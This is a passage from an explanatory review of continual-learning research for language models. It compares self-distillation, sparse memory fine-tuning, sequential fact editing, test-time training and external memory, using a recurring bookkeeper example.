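Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the fine-tuned model's probability of giving that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the original model uses two correct wordings equally often. D is about 0.02 for a fine-tuned model that uses them 60% and 40% of the time, and about 0.51 for one that uses them 90% and 10% of the time, although both models are always right.

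Many different models can be equally good at a new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original, because it can only reward answers that the model already gives. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate someone else's answers, however different they are from its own.

To test this many times with little compute, Shenfeld and colleagues used a tiny network that sorted pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so the network could answer "2" to a picture of a 4. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on D accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34–58%. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would keep D smallest. Fine-tuning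 on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the benefit comes from staying close to the original model rather than from the rewards themselves.

In the language models, D accounted for 71% of the variation. That makes it a useful warning sign, since a developer can calculate it without testing everything the model used to know. But the researchers can't yet explain why a large shift on one task damages others, and they don't know whether the pattern holds for frontier models. They also repeated the chemistry fine-tuning experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found the same trade-off at each size. This conflicts with the evidence Lampinen cites that larger networks forget less, though a fivefold range of sizes is quite narrow.

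Reinforcement learning is also seriously limited as a way to teach facts, because it can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes gives one, and the model may never guess an arbitrary fact about a firm it has not heard of.

### A model that teaches itself

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to train a model on its own answers without a reward. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), is a form of context distillation, with one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt x and a demonstration c, which is an example of a good response, while the student receives only the prompt. The student writes an answer, and at each token the software compares its probabilities with those of the teacher, given the same words so far. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer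 together. In theory, it reduces

average over the student's answers y of log( π(y|x) / π(y|x, c) )

where the top of the fraction is the student's probability for its answer and the bottom is the teacher's. In practice, comparing the two in the opposite direction worked better. The teacher's weights follow a moving average of the student's, so its advice changes only gradually.

For the bookkeeper, the demonstration could be one of Monday's corrected reports. If the student begins a report with the quarter from January, the teacher gives April a much higher probability at that point, and training makes the student more likely to write April. Earlier forms of context distillation usually trained the student on text the teacher had written, so the student got no guidance on its own mistakes.

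This can work only if the demonstration makes the model a good teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them with a suitable demonstration. The model given demonstrations also stayed closer to the original model, at a distance of 0.68 on a version of the KL measure, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

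Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the model could learn new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. When every detail had to be right, it answered 89% of questions correctly after SDFT, 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after continued pretraining on the articles. A model that always had the right article in its context, as it would if retrieval worked perfectly, scored 91%, so SDFT was only two points below it. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%.

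In another experiment, a model learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in turn. With SDFT, it improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell soon after training moved to the next.

This is some of the best evidence that learning in the weights can accumulate, but the sequence had only three stages, each with a prepared set of demonstrations. The disaster facts formed a single collection, so the test didn't show what happens to the first fact after a long series of separate updates. SDFT also needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took roughly four times as long. The model still lost some earlier abilities, and the researchers haven't yet tested learning from noisy material such as user conversations, which they leave to future work.

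SDFT's results improved with model size. On the chemistry questions it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, four percentage points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at learning from a demonstration in context. If the trend continues, frontier models would be much better at teaching themselves than the models in these experiments.

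SDFT still has no built-in limit on how much one demonstration can change the model. *iSDFT* (2026) describes it as the choice with maximum plasticity, because it trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities fully, when it could move the model only part of the way towards them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the demonstration determines how much probability the teacher leaves on the model's old behaviour. A misleading demonstration could therefore do real damage, which matters if users supply the demonstrations.

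### Updating a few memory slots

Another way to protect old knowledge is to leave most of the weights unchanged. Jessy Lin, one of Engram's founders, worked on this at Meta. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model in which a table of one million memory slots replaces one of the feedforward blocks. Each slot holds a list of trainable numbers, and the network uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for any one token.

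Training every slot that the new material uses still causes forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general work. The method therefore looks for slots that matter to the new material but are otherwise little used. It borrows a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot's share of all look-ups on the new material) × log( (B + 1) / (b + 1) )

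B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, however often the new material uses it. If only nine batches use a slot, the formula multiplies its share by about 4.6. Training then changes the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

The researchers taught 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz, one at a time, to models with about 1.3 billion weights. The models' scores on a different set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which updated 500 slots at each step and learned the new facts at least as well. One fact was that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The various wordings of this fact shared 169 slots with the question,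 and changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer it.

Part of the sparse method's advantage came from its training algorithm, which was simpler than that of the other two methods. Lin and colleagues found that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same algorithm. Switching the other two to the simpler algorithm made them forget less, but they also learned less.

The 11% figure measures damage to general knowledge. The score on the trivia facts covers all 1,000 together, so it doesn't show whether the model remembered the first ones as well as the last. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural way to handle facts like these today. They hope eventually to improve models at work such as programming, where it is harder to know what to retrieve.

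Their method originally required a model built with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the slots to already pretrained models, which would make the method much easier for developers to adopt. In its tests, these models learned quickly and forgot little, while models given ordinary fine-tuning learned less and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

### Twenty facts in a row

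O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, tested a situation very close to the bookkeeper's. He and Partridge had earlier argued that information has to move into the weights, and the results were awkward for that position.

The main experiments use Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and 247 one-sentence facts about invented things. Most contradict what a model would predict. For example, Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The experiments train a LoRA adapter on each fact and merge it into the weights before the next fact arrives. The model then answers five types of question.

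| Type of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is unusual about Zorvathine's response to temperature? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to solid Zorvathine when it gets colder than −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn a solid piece of it into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a solid Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
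| Counterfactual | Does cooling solid Zorvathine melt it or freeze it? | It melts it |

Strict grading requires an answer to state the conclusion itself. Lenient grading also accepts a statement that implies the conclusion, so a model that answers the container question with Zorvathine's melting point passes only the lenient test. The original model answered about 4% of the questions correctly. With the fact in its prompt, it scored 75–99% under strict grading, depending on the type of question.

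O'Neill compared training on near-identical repetitions of a fact with training on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Repetition did better on recall questions, scoring 97% against 88%. But on counterfactual questions it stayed at 21–23% however long the training lasted, while varied examples reached 45–50%. On composition questions, repetition scored about 40% and varied examples about 60%, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt.

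The varied examples did not have to state the conclusions to help. In a further test, O'Neill replaced the repeated sentence with 24 different restatements and recall questions, which cut the gap between lenient and strict accuracy from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4. This fits the earlier result from *New News* that a model learns more from practice questions than from the original news item, although paraphrases alone helped little in that study.

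The difference grew with more writes. After twenty sequential writes, strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. Distillation variants scored between 13% and 31%. In the longest runs, of 100 writes, accuracy with varied examples settled at 25–28%.

The 46% compares with 75–99% under strict grading when the fact was in the prompt. (O'Neill's overall figure of 91% is from lenient grading.) Some of the shortfall was there from the start, since varied examples scored only 71–72% immediately after a single write in a separate test on 40 facts. Later writes seem to have caused much of the rest. By the twentieth fact, a model trained in the best of these ways would get most of the bookkeeper's questions wrong, while a note in the prompt would usually still work.

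### The effect of later facts

When every fact is taught the same way, it is unclear whether varied examples make a fact more likely to survive later training or make later facts less damaging to earlier ones. O'Neill separated the two effects by teaching 24 facts with one method, then ten more with either the same method or the other. The table gives the final accuracy on the first 24 facts, counting only questions that the model initially answered correctly under both methods.

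| Training for the earlier fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing how the model learned the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average, while changing how it learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. The bookkeeper's developer could therefore prepare excellent training material for the April rule, and the model could still lose the rule because it was trained the next day on someone else's correction, written as a repeated sentence. A shared model that updates from use would need a minimum standard for every update, including those from customers who care only about their own updates.

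However, the repeated statements seem to have damaged the model more broadly. Even when O'Neill put a fact back in the prompt, accuracy was 45.5 points lower if later facts had been trained in as repeated statements than if they had been trained in as varied ones. Some of what looks like forgetting may be a general decline in the model's ability to answer questions.

Predicting the damage also proved difficult. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, simple calculus estimates the change in the error on an earlier fact as

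estimated change = g · Δθ

where g shows how that error responds to each weight. The estimate closely matched the immediate effect of the next update, with a correlation of 0.795. But its correlation with forgetting after the whole sequence was −0.258, so it was useless as a long-range forecast. O'Neill also tried removing the part of each update that conflicted with earlier facts. This improved retention by only 1.4 points over ordinary training, no better than removing a random part of the same size.

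### Protecting the model's other abilities

The July 2026 version of O'Neill's paper describes a more successful attempt to protect general ability. In one run of twenty facts, the distillation teacher was the latest updated version of the model. General ability fell by 31 points and the model kept 21% of the earlier facts, although the 21% figure counts answers that ran on endlessly as failures. In another run, the teacher stayed a frozen copy of the original model, with the new fact in its prompt. General ability rose by two points and the model kept 54% of the facts.

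This experiment had its own questions and training budget, so its 54% is not directly comparable with the earlier 46%. Within the experiment, though, a fixed teacher clearly helped. This suggests that SDFT could have problems over longer sequences, because its teacher gradually follows the student. Three skills may be too few for errors to build up. A fixed teacher avoids this, but because it never learns, it can't relate a new fact to one the student learned earlier unless both are in its prompt.

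O'Neill also tried penalizing how far each update moved the model. With repeated statements and no penalty, learning twenty facts lowered the model's general ability by 66 points and left 1% accuracy on the earlier facts. With a strong penalty, the loss was 5 points and accuracy on the earlier facts was 36%. The model still ended up far from the original, so distance can't be the whole cause of the damage, although across different methods greater distance had gone with greater damage, as *RL's Razor* would predict.

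### Stored but out of reach

A fact that the model can no longer use may still have left a trace. O'Neill examined 54 facts that the model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer use to answer any question. Just after the model learned each fact, it assigned the original sentence a higher log-probability than before, and a median of 69% of that gain remained. In 68.8% of the wrong answers, the model gave the newest fact instead.

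This suggests that later training partly redirected the questions to a different answer but left much of the old information in place. This pattern resembles the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found in facts from Wikipedia. O'Neill cites work by Zheng and colleagues on "spurious forgetting" (ICLR 2025) that reached a similar conclusion. In that work, training on a few unrelated examples could reverse an apparent loss.

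The 69% is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a model can keep that much of the gain and still become far less likely to produce the Zorvathine sentence. If training raised the sentence's log-probability by 40, keeping 69% would leave a gain of 27.6. The sentence would still be far more likely than it was before training, but about 240,000 times (e^12.4) less likely than it was just after.

O'Neill cautions that the probability of one sentence doesn't show that the model can recover the fact, and that he hasn't identified how the model loses access to it. With varied examples, the model failed every question about only three facts, which is too few to support a conclusion.

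Putting the facts back in the prompt worked much better than relying on the trace. After twenty writes with varied examples, the model scored 77% on application and composition questions when the prompt included the relevant fact. The July version also found that a model often couldn't use two written facts together, even when it could answer questions about each separately, although this test covered only 14 pairs. O'Neill's explanation is that the weights hold the content without an "address", a general way to reach it. The model can find a fact when a question happens to lead to it, but can't look it up whenever it might be relevant. A note in the context doesn't have this problem, provided someone or something has put the right note there.

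### A more cautious conclusion

The July abstract of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* ended by recommending context as the reliable channel, "rather than the weights", for facts that a model must combine or keep through later updates. The revised version of October 2026 instead ends by presenting the work as a framework for studying successive updates, and leaves longer sequences and more targeted editing methods to future research.

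The revision also gives more weight to alternative explanations. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, so some of the benefit of variety may come from smaller updates. Even with varied examples, average scores on general benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty writes, and accuracy on new facts in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. The July abstract had said that the model's use of facts in context barely suffered.

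The experiments still favour context for the kind of fact they tested. They show that several obvious ways of writing facts into the weights work badly when facts are added one after another, but they don't rule out a method that works. They cover only a small set of training methods, and O'Neill's main comparison did not include memory slots like those that Lin and colleagues used.

### Losing the ability to learn

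O'Neill's models lost old facts but could still learn new ones. In one set of experiments, accuracy just after each write was 76–78%, and the models learned the twentieth fact as reliably as the first. Over a much longer period, a network may also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests whether larger models avoid this. Models with 5 to 314 million weights are trained on eight languages in rotation. At intervals, a copy of each model is trained on Vietnamese, which is not one of the eight. If the copy learns Vietnamese more slowly than earlier copies did, the model has begun to lose plasticity.

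Every size of model eventually reached that point, but the larger ones took longer. The best-fitting formula was

ln T = a + b × ln P

where T is the number of tasks before the decline begins, P is the number of weights, and a and b are constants. Under this formula, multiplying the size of the model by some factor always multiplies T by a fixed factor, which in these experiments was smaller. If b were 0.5, for example, a model ten times as large would last only about 3.2 times as long. Scale would then delay the problem at an increasingly steep price.

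The formula is a weak guide to when frontier models would be affected, because they are so much larger than these models, and few products would train a model on the same eight languages in an endless cycle. Developers may also be able to prepare a model for further learning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, found that models learned better afterwards when they were pretrained with stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. The model with the lowest error at the end of pretraining was not necessarily the best after further training, so developers who choose models by their pretraining error may be giving up some ability to learn later.

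### From small models to frontier systems

The models that learned facts in these experiments had between about 1 and 8 billion weights, and SDFT's chemistry test went up to 14 billion. The SDFT results suggest that larger models should be better at teaching themselves. Larger models also have more room for new facts, but even a small model has room for twenty sentences. If the difficulty is recalling facts rather than storing them, size may help less, because Calderon and colleagues found that it improved storage more than recall. O'Neill repeated part of his work with a model of 8 billion weights and found the same gap between reciting a fact and using it. He tested facts straight after a single write, so we can infer little from this about how well larger models retain them.

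The invented facts may make the problem look worse than it is. A metal that melts in the cold contradicts almost everything a model has read about metals, and O'Neill cites *Believe It or Not* (2025), by Slocum and colleagues, among the evidence that such contradictions are harder to instil deeply. The April rule is much less strange, because many firms begin their year in April and the model only has to learn that this is one of them. The rule would also appear across her firm's accounts, letters and tax forms, and that kind of variety helped in the experiments.

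The task would also be harder in real use. A product with millions of users would need to learn far more than twenty facts in sequence, and real corrections can be wrong, contradict one another, or may soon go out of date. A commercial developer could probably reduce the damage by training on many corrections together with older data, but that is close to ordinary retraining.

The results for facts may also not apply to skills. O'Neill notes that his experiments leave this open, and SDFT's model did retain three skills learned in sequence. But three skills, each with its own prepared set of expert demonstrations, are far less than an employee learns in a year.

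## When changing the weights does better than changing the context

The bookkeeper's work can change in several ways over a year. She may take on payroll for the first time. A client may move, leaving the wrong address in her files. Her clients' spending may shift gradually. Her own actions also change her later work, since where she files an invoice in March decides where she has to look for it in June. The case for learning in the weights is strongest if text in the context can't handle some of these changes, so it matters which method handles which kind.

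*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on roughly these four kinds of change. Most of its experiments use Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode switched off.

### Eight methods and two measures of transfer

Each method learns from a series of stages and passes something on from one stage to the next.

| Method | What it changes | What it passes on |
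|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions in the prompt, by rewriting them and testing the result | The best prompt |
| ACE | A playbook of notes, entry by entry | The playbook |
| SFT (ordinary fine-tuning) | All the weights, to imitate given answers | The weights |
| SDFT (self-distillation) | All the weights, to match a teacher | The weights, which also become the next teacher |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | All the weights, to favour the better answers in a group of attempts | The weights |
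| SDPO | All the weights, to prefer the model's better answers to its worse ones | The weights |
| Cartridges | A trained block of working memory | Nothing; each stage builds a new block from all the material so far |
| In-place TTT | Some of the weights while the model reads, with a reset after each input | The starting weights, after some further training |

This comparison uses an adapted version of SDFT. In the original, the teacher sees a demonstration and its weights gradually follow the student's. Here the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage, so training pulls the student back towards its earlier answers. That should help the model keep old skills, but it should also make outdated beliefs harder to replace. The original method might have done better or worse.

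After every stage, the researchers test the model on all the tasks, including those it hasn't trained on yet. If R(i, j) is the score on task j after stage i, R(0, j) is the original model's score, and there are K stages, then

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k = 2 to K

Backward transfer is how much a task's score changes between the end of its own training stage and the end of the whole series. Forward transfer is how much the earlier stages help with a task before the model trains on it. The scores below are invented and describe a model that learns three of the bookkeeper's tasks in turn.

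| After training on | Invoices | Payroll | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Invoices | 70 | 34 | 50 |
| Payroll | 60 | 65 | 56 |
| Tax | 55 | 59 | 80 |

Invoices fell from 70 to 55 and payroll from 65 to 59, so backward transfer is (−15 − 6) / 2 = −10.5. Payroll had risen from 30 to 34 and tax from 50 to 56 before their own stages, so forward transfer is (4 + 6) / 2 = 5. A model that learned nothing would have a backward transfer of zero, which looks better than −10.5. The averages therefore mean little without the individual scores, and the paper mostly plots those scores.

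### New domains

The first series went from using software tools to numerical questions about company finances, then to biology, with 500 training examples for each.

GEPA raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. ACE held up slightly better but also lost much of its gain. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above those of the original model. SDPO also finished above the original model in finance and biology, and both SDFT and SDPO kept tool use at around 55–60%. Scores with Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or fell.

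This is good evidence that one set of weights can accumulate several skills. It is much weaker evidence that text can't do the same, because the rules made each prompt method carry a single prompt from task to task. GEPA lost its finance instructions when it rewrote the prompt for biology. A company could save both prompts and load the right one, as the prosaic scheme described earlier does with documentation on disk. Having only one prompt would be a handicap only where the software couldn't tell which task it had been given.

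The scoring also exaggerates forgetting. Each task had its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a model that answered a finance question correctly but in the biology test's format got no credit.

### Changed facts

To test whether a model can replace an outdated fact without altering others, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They collected 500 changed facts for each of three intervals, such as the name of São Paulo's twin city. They also used a fixed set of 50 unchanged facts to check whether the updates damaged the model's other knowledge.

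GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, with 0.18 in the first interval and 0.24 in the third (1 means every answer was right), but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT failed to replace the outdated facts, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that change the weights. On changed facts it averaged 1.6 percentage points above the original model, with a gain of 6.2 points in its best interval, and its score on the unchanged facts did not fall.

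Many Wikipedia edits change only the wording or layout of an entry, so the researchers repeated the test with cleaner data. They kept only types of fact with a single checkable answer, had a language model discard edits that changed nothing of substance, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT still didn't teach the model the changed facts, but it no longer made the model worse on the unchanged ones. SDFT's failure to update the model therefore looks real, while the damage in the first test probably came from the noisy data and all-or-nothing scoring. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

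These are small gains from low scores, and the training was very brief, with the weight-changing methods going through the 500 facts once in about 16 updates. O'Neill, like Park and colleagues, used many examples for each fact. One pass over bare questions and answers was unlikely to teach the model much, whatever the method. The paper also lists 50 test facts for each interval separately from the 500 training facts, without saying whether the two sets overlap. If they don't, a model could learn everything in its training data and still miss the test facts.

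GEPA had an advantage here, because its optimiser received rewards for answering questions about changed facts and none for protecting unchanged facts. But the most important omission is retrieval, which none of the eight methods uses, although searching for the current Wikipedia article is the obvious way to handle a changed fact. In the tests of the original SDFT, a model that always had the right article in its context did slightly better than SDFT. The paper's conclusion that prompts alone are not enough in most settings therefore doesn't apply to a system that also has a good search tool.

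### Slow drift

In the third series, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. The researchers trained it on about 500 reports from each year, in order from 2015 to 2020, and tested it on 50 others from each year. Some patterns that predict prices last for years, and others stop working when the market changes. The original model was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

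Prompt-based methods did badly at this. ACE improved on past years but failed on future ones, and GEPA also got worse on future years. GEPA's rewritten prompts contained generic advice on financial analysis instead of ways to separate lasting patterns from passing ones. GRPO got worse on past and future years, probably because it rewarded whichever answers happened to match very noisy results. SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future years. Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both. In-place TTT averaged 46.9%.

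Pulling a model back towards its earlier answers could well help here, because it stops one unusual year from changing the model too much. The same pull would make SDFT slow to update when a fact changes. This trade-off is plausible, but the 62% is weak evidence for it. By the end of the series only 2020 was still in the future, so 62% is about 31 correct answers out of 50. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. SDFT also did no better than guessing on the years it had already trained on, which makes it less likely that it had learned a lasting pattern.

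### An agent's own actions

In the last series, the model worked in simulated web applications where each step depended on earlier steps. In an email application, for example, it had to create a label, rename it, and apply it to a particular message. A program checked the state of the application after each step, so the model got no credit for merely claiming to have finished.

The researchers tried only two of the eight methods here, on different models. With ACE, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights used its own attempts to write advice for later ones, and its success on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. Before fine-tuning, the model with 8 billion weights never completed a chain of three or more steps. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by larger models, it completed 40% of the three-step chains, 20% of the five-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step chains.

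Both methods clearly helped, and a playbook of notes had its best results here. We can't tell from these results which method is better, because the models differed in size and one learned from its own experience while the other copied a teacher. ACE also had no separate set of test chains, so some of its gain may not carry over to new tasks. Still, a playbook that prevents the same mistake in the bookkeeper's email program next week would be useful to her even if it helped with little else.

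### Learning while reading

Most of these methods train the model between tasks. A model can also update its weights while it reads a single long text, as TTT-E2E does (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*). TTT-E2E's attention covers only about the most recent 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes a training step that would have made those tokens easier to predict, so it updates its weights 128 times over a text of 128,000 tokens.

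The updates change only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. When the model writes a long answer, it trains on its own output in the same way once it has produced enough text.

An ordinary model is not prepared for this, because pretraining looks for weights that predict well as they are. Tandon and colleagues put the model through the same updates during training and choose its starting weights, W₀, to reduce

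L(W₀) = average over all chunks i of (error on chunk i with weights Wᵢ₋₁)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ is W₀ after the updates on all the earlier chunks. The calculation favours starting weights that improve quickly as the model reads. This is a limited form of the "learning for the future" that Lampinen describes, since the future here extends only to the end of the text.

At 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted long texts slightly better than a transformer with full attention, which can look back at every earlier token. It also processed a text of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. Its main drawback is slow training, which took 3.4 times as long as for the ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens, because the developer has to calculate how each small update affects the later ones. Tandon and colleagues regard this as a significant limitation because most pretraining uses short texts. They suggest adding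 the method to a model that has already gone through ordinary pretraining.

The updates are poor at keeping exact details. In one test, the researchers hid a passkey in a long text and asked the model for it at the end.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share of the text within the 8,000-token window | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
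| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E's score is almost the same as the share of the text it could still see, so the updates seem to have preserved hardly any of the passkeys that had left the window. A model with the same window and no updates scored about the same. Tandon and colleagues expected this, because compression drops details that seem irrelevant, and a random passkey is irrelevant to the rest of a book. But a detail such as the month in which a firm's financial year begins may also seem irrelevant at first and later be needed for a report.

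TTT-E2E resets the weights to W₀ before each new text, so if the bookkeeper explained the April rule on Monday, the model would start Tuesday without it. An operator could in principle save the updated weights. For the version with 760 million weights, this would take 176 megabytes per conversation (88 million numbers at two bytes each). The experiments don't test whether the saved weights would help in a later session, though Tandon and colleagues mention a study of robots in which leaving out the reset brought a much larger improvement.

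*Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a later method in which the model selects the relevant passages, then trains only on those. The selection adds a delay at the start, but on longer texts the method takes less compute than some other forms of test-time training.

### A trained block of working memory

Cartridges fall between changing the context and changing the weights. A cartridge is a small, trained substitute for the working memory that a transformer builds up as it reads a text. The software loads the cartridge before each question, as if the model had just read the text, and the main weights never change.

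In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the model prepared each cartridge by writing 8,192 practice conversations about the material. Some contained questions about it, while others contained summaries, reorganised versions or possible uses. Context distillation then trained the cartridge, a block the size of 2,048 tokens, so that the model could answer from it without the material.

The bookkeeper's firm could have its own cartridge, swap it for a new one when the handbook changed, and delete it without affecting other customers. The cartridge would use far less working memory than the full handbook. But as with any block of trained numbers, people couldn't read it, and it would work with only one model.

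The model learned little from cartridges in the comparison, but the cartridges had to hold a lot of text. By the sixth year of company reports, the source material came to about 37 million tokens, or about 18,000 for every position in the block. A handbook of 50,000 tokens would come to only about 24 per position. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well a cartridge could hold one firm's handbook, though they suggest that a small fixed block can't absorb new material indefinitely.

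### Discovery

Aubakirova and Bornstein relied on an analogy with Andrew Wiles, which they took from Yu Sun, to argue that discovery may require changes to the weights. Sun has since helped to test the idea directly in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026). Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a model on its own attempts to solve a difficult problem.

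An open model called gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds. A program scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning updates a LoRA adapter. New attempts usually start from a promising earlier solution stored in an archive. A run costs around $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one exceptional answer. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt the weight

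w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the attempts)

where R is its score and β sets how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose three attempts score 1, a fourth scores 2, and β is 2. The fourth gets a weight of 2.84 and the others 0.39 each. Training then makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely and the rest less likely, apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

One of the problems, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, asks how to divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no single difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. Mathematicians look for the lowest possible value of a constant that measures this. The best human result was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches with fixed models, had lowered it to 0.380924. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. The same open model, without any training, reached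 0.380906 by making 25,600 independent attempts. Beating the earlier record therefore did not require new weights, although training led to a better result.

On a second problem, TTT-Discover set another record, and on a third it fell short of AlphaEvolve. It also wrote a faster program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. For that task, the researchers switched off the training and the archive in separate tests. The table gives the running time of the best program in microseconds. The best human program took 1,371.

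| | Weights trained | Weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from earlier solutions | 1,203 | 2,061 |
| Starts afresh each time | 5,274 | 5,352 |

Training made almost no difference without the archive. The archive helped greatly even with fixed weights, but only the two together beat the best human. The archive stores earlier programs as text, which makes it a form of external memory, so the experiment supports using external memory as much as it supports training. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

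Better notes may even make weight updates unnecessary. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that a model with fixed weights and an external memory updated during the search did better than test-time training. The result held across five tasks, three models and two search systems, including TTT-Discover. With Qwen3-8B, the memory method used 83–85% less computation and took about half the time, even though TTT-Discover trains only an adapter.

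Another result supports the opposite conclusion. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. A small model suggests changes to an earlier solution, and a large model with fixed weights writes the new program. The researchers trained only the small model and compared it with an untrained copy in the same system. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, training raised the score from 84.85 to 91.89, above the best human solution's 89.10. On the protein calculation, training cut the running time only from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds. Showing the small model two earlier solutions instead of one cut the time further, to 1,167 microseconds, but lowered the packing score to 82.12.

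Training can therefore help a system with a given memory, though a better memory can help more. These results don't show whether training would still help a system that already had the best available memory. They do show that a model can find something new without changing its weights. On the packing puzzle, CORAL scored 89.40, just above the best human solution, using models with fixed weights that shared a memory and could search the web.

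However, all of these problems are much easier to search than Wiles's was, because a program could score every attempt and detect even slight improvements. TTT-Discover needs such gradual scores, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues name problems with simple right-or-wrong answers as the most important direction for future work. They also point out that AlphaProof used test-time training on Olympiad problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a set of easier ones to practise on, which gave the system something to learn from before it could solve the original. That makes training on a single problem more promising for proofs, but Olympiad problems already have solutions, and Wiles had to develop new techniques.

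The success of TTT-Discover would also do little to make models more capable as people use them. The method trains a model to produce one excellent solution to one problem, and it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else. The lasting product is the program or mathematical construction the model finds, which anyone can store as text.

### Combining the two

Several of these experiments worked best with both kinds of learning, and Dorovatas and colleagues propose a three-part system that combines them. A core model would hold general knowledge and skills in its weights, a small working memory would hold whatever the current task needs, and a long-term memory would keep facts, events and personal experience between tasks.

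While working, the system would learn quickly by storing experiences in the long-term memory and retrieving the relevant ones, leaving the core model unchanged. Once enough experience had built up, the system would replay its memories in a separate phase with no outside input and train the core model on what they had in common. It would also compress the long-term memory and delete what it no longer needed. Dorovatas and colleagues compare this to the brain, where the hippocampus records episodes quickly and the cortex absorbs general patterns from them more slowly, often during sleep.

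The training phase is meant to improve general ability, not to copy the whole memory into the weights. The bookkeeper's April rule would stay in the long-term memory, where she could correct it. After training on work for many firms with different financial years, the core model might learn to check a firm's financial year before writing any report. This division fits the evidence fairly well. Facts that change are easier to replace when they are stored outside the weights, and the comparison on Qwen3-8B suggests that one set of weights can accumulate skills from different tasks.

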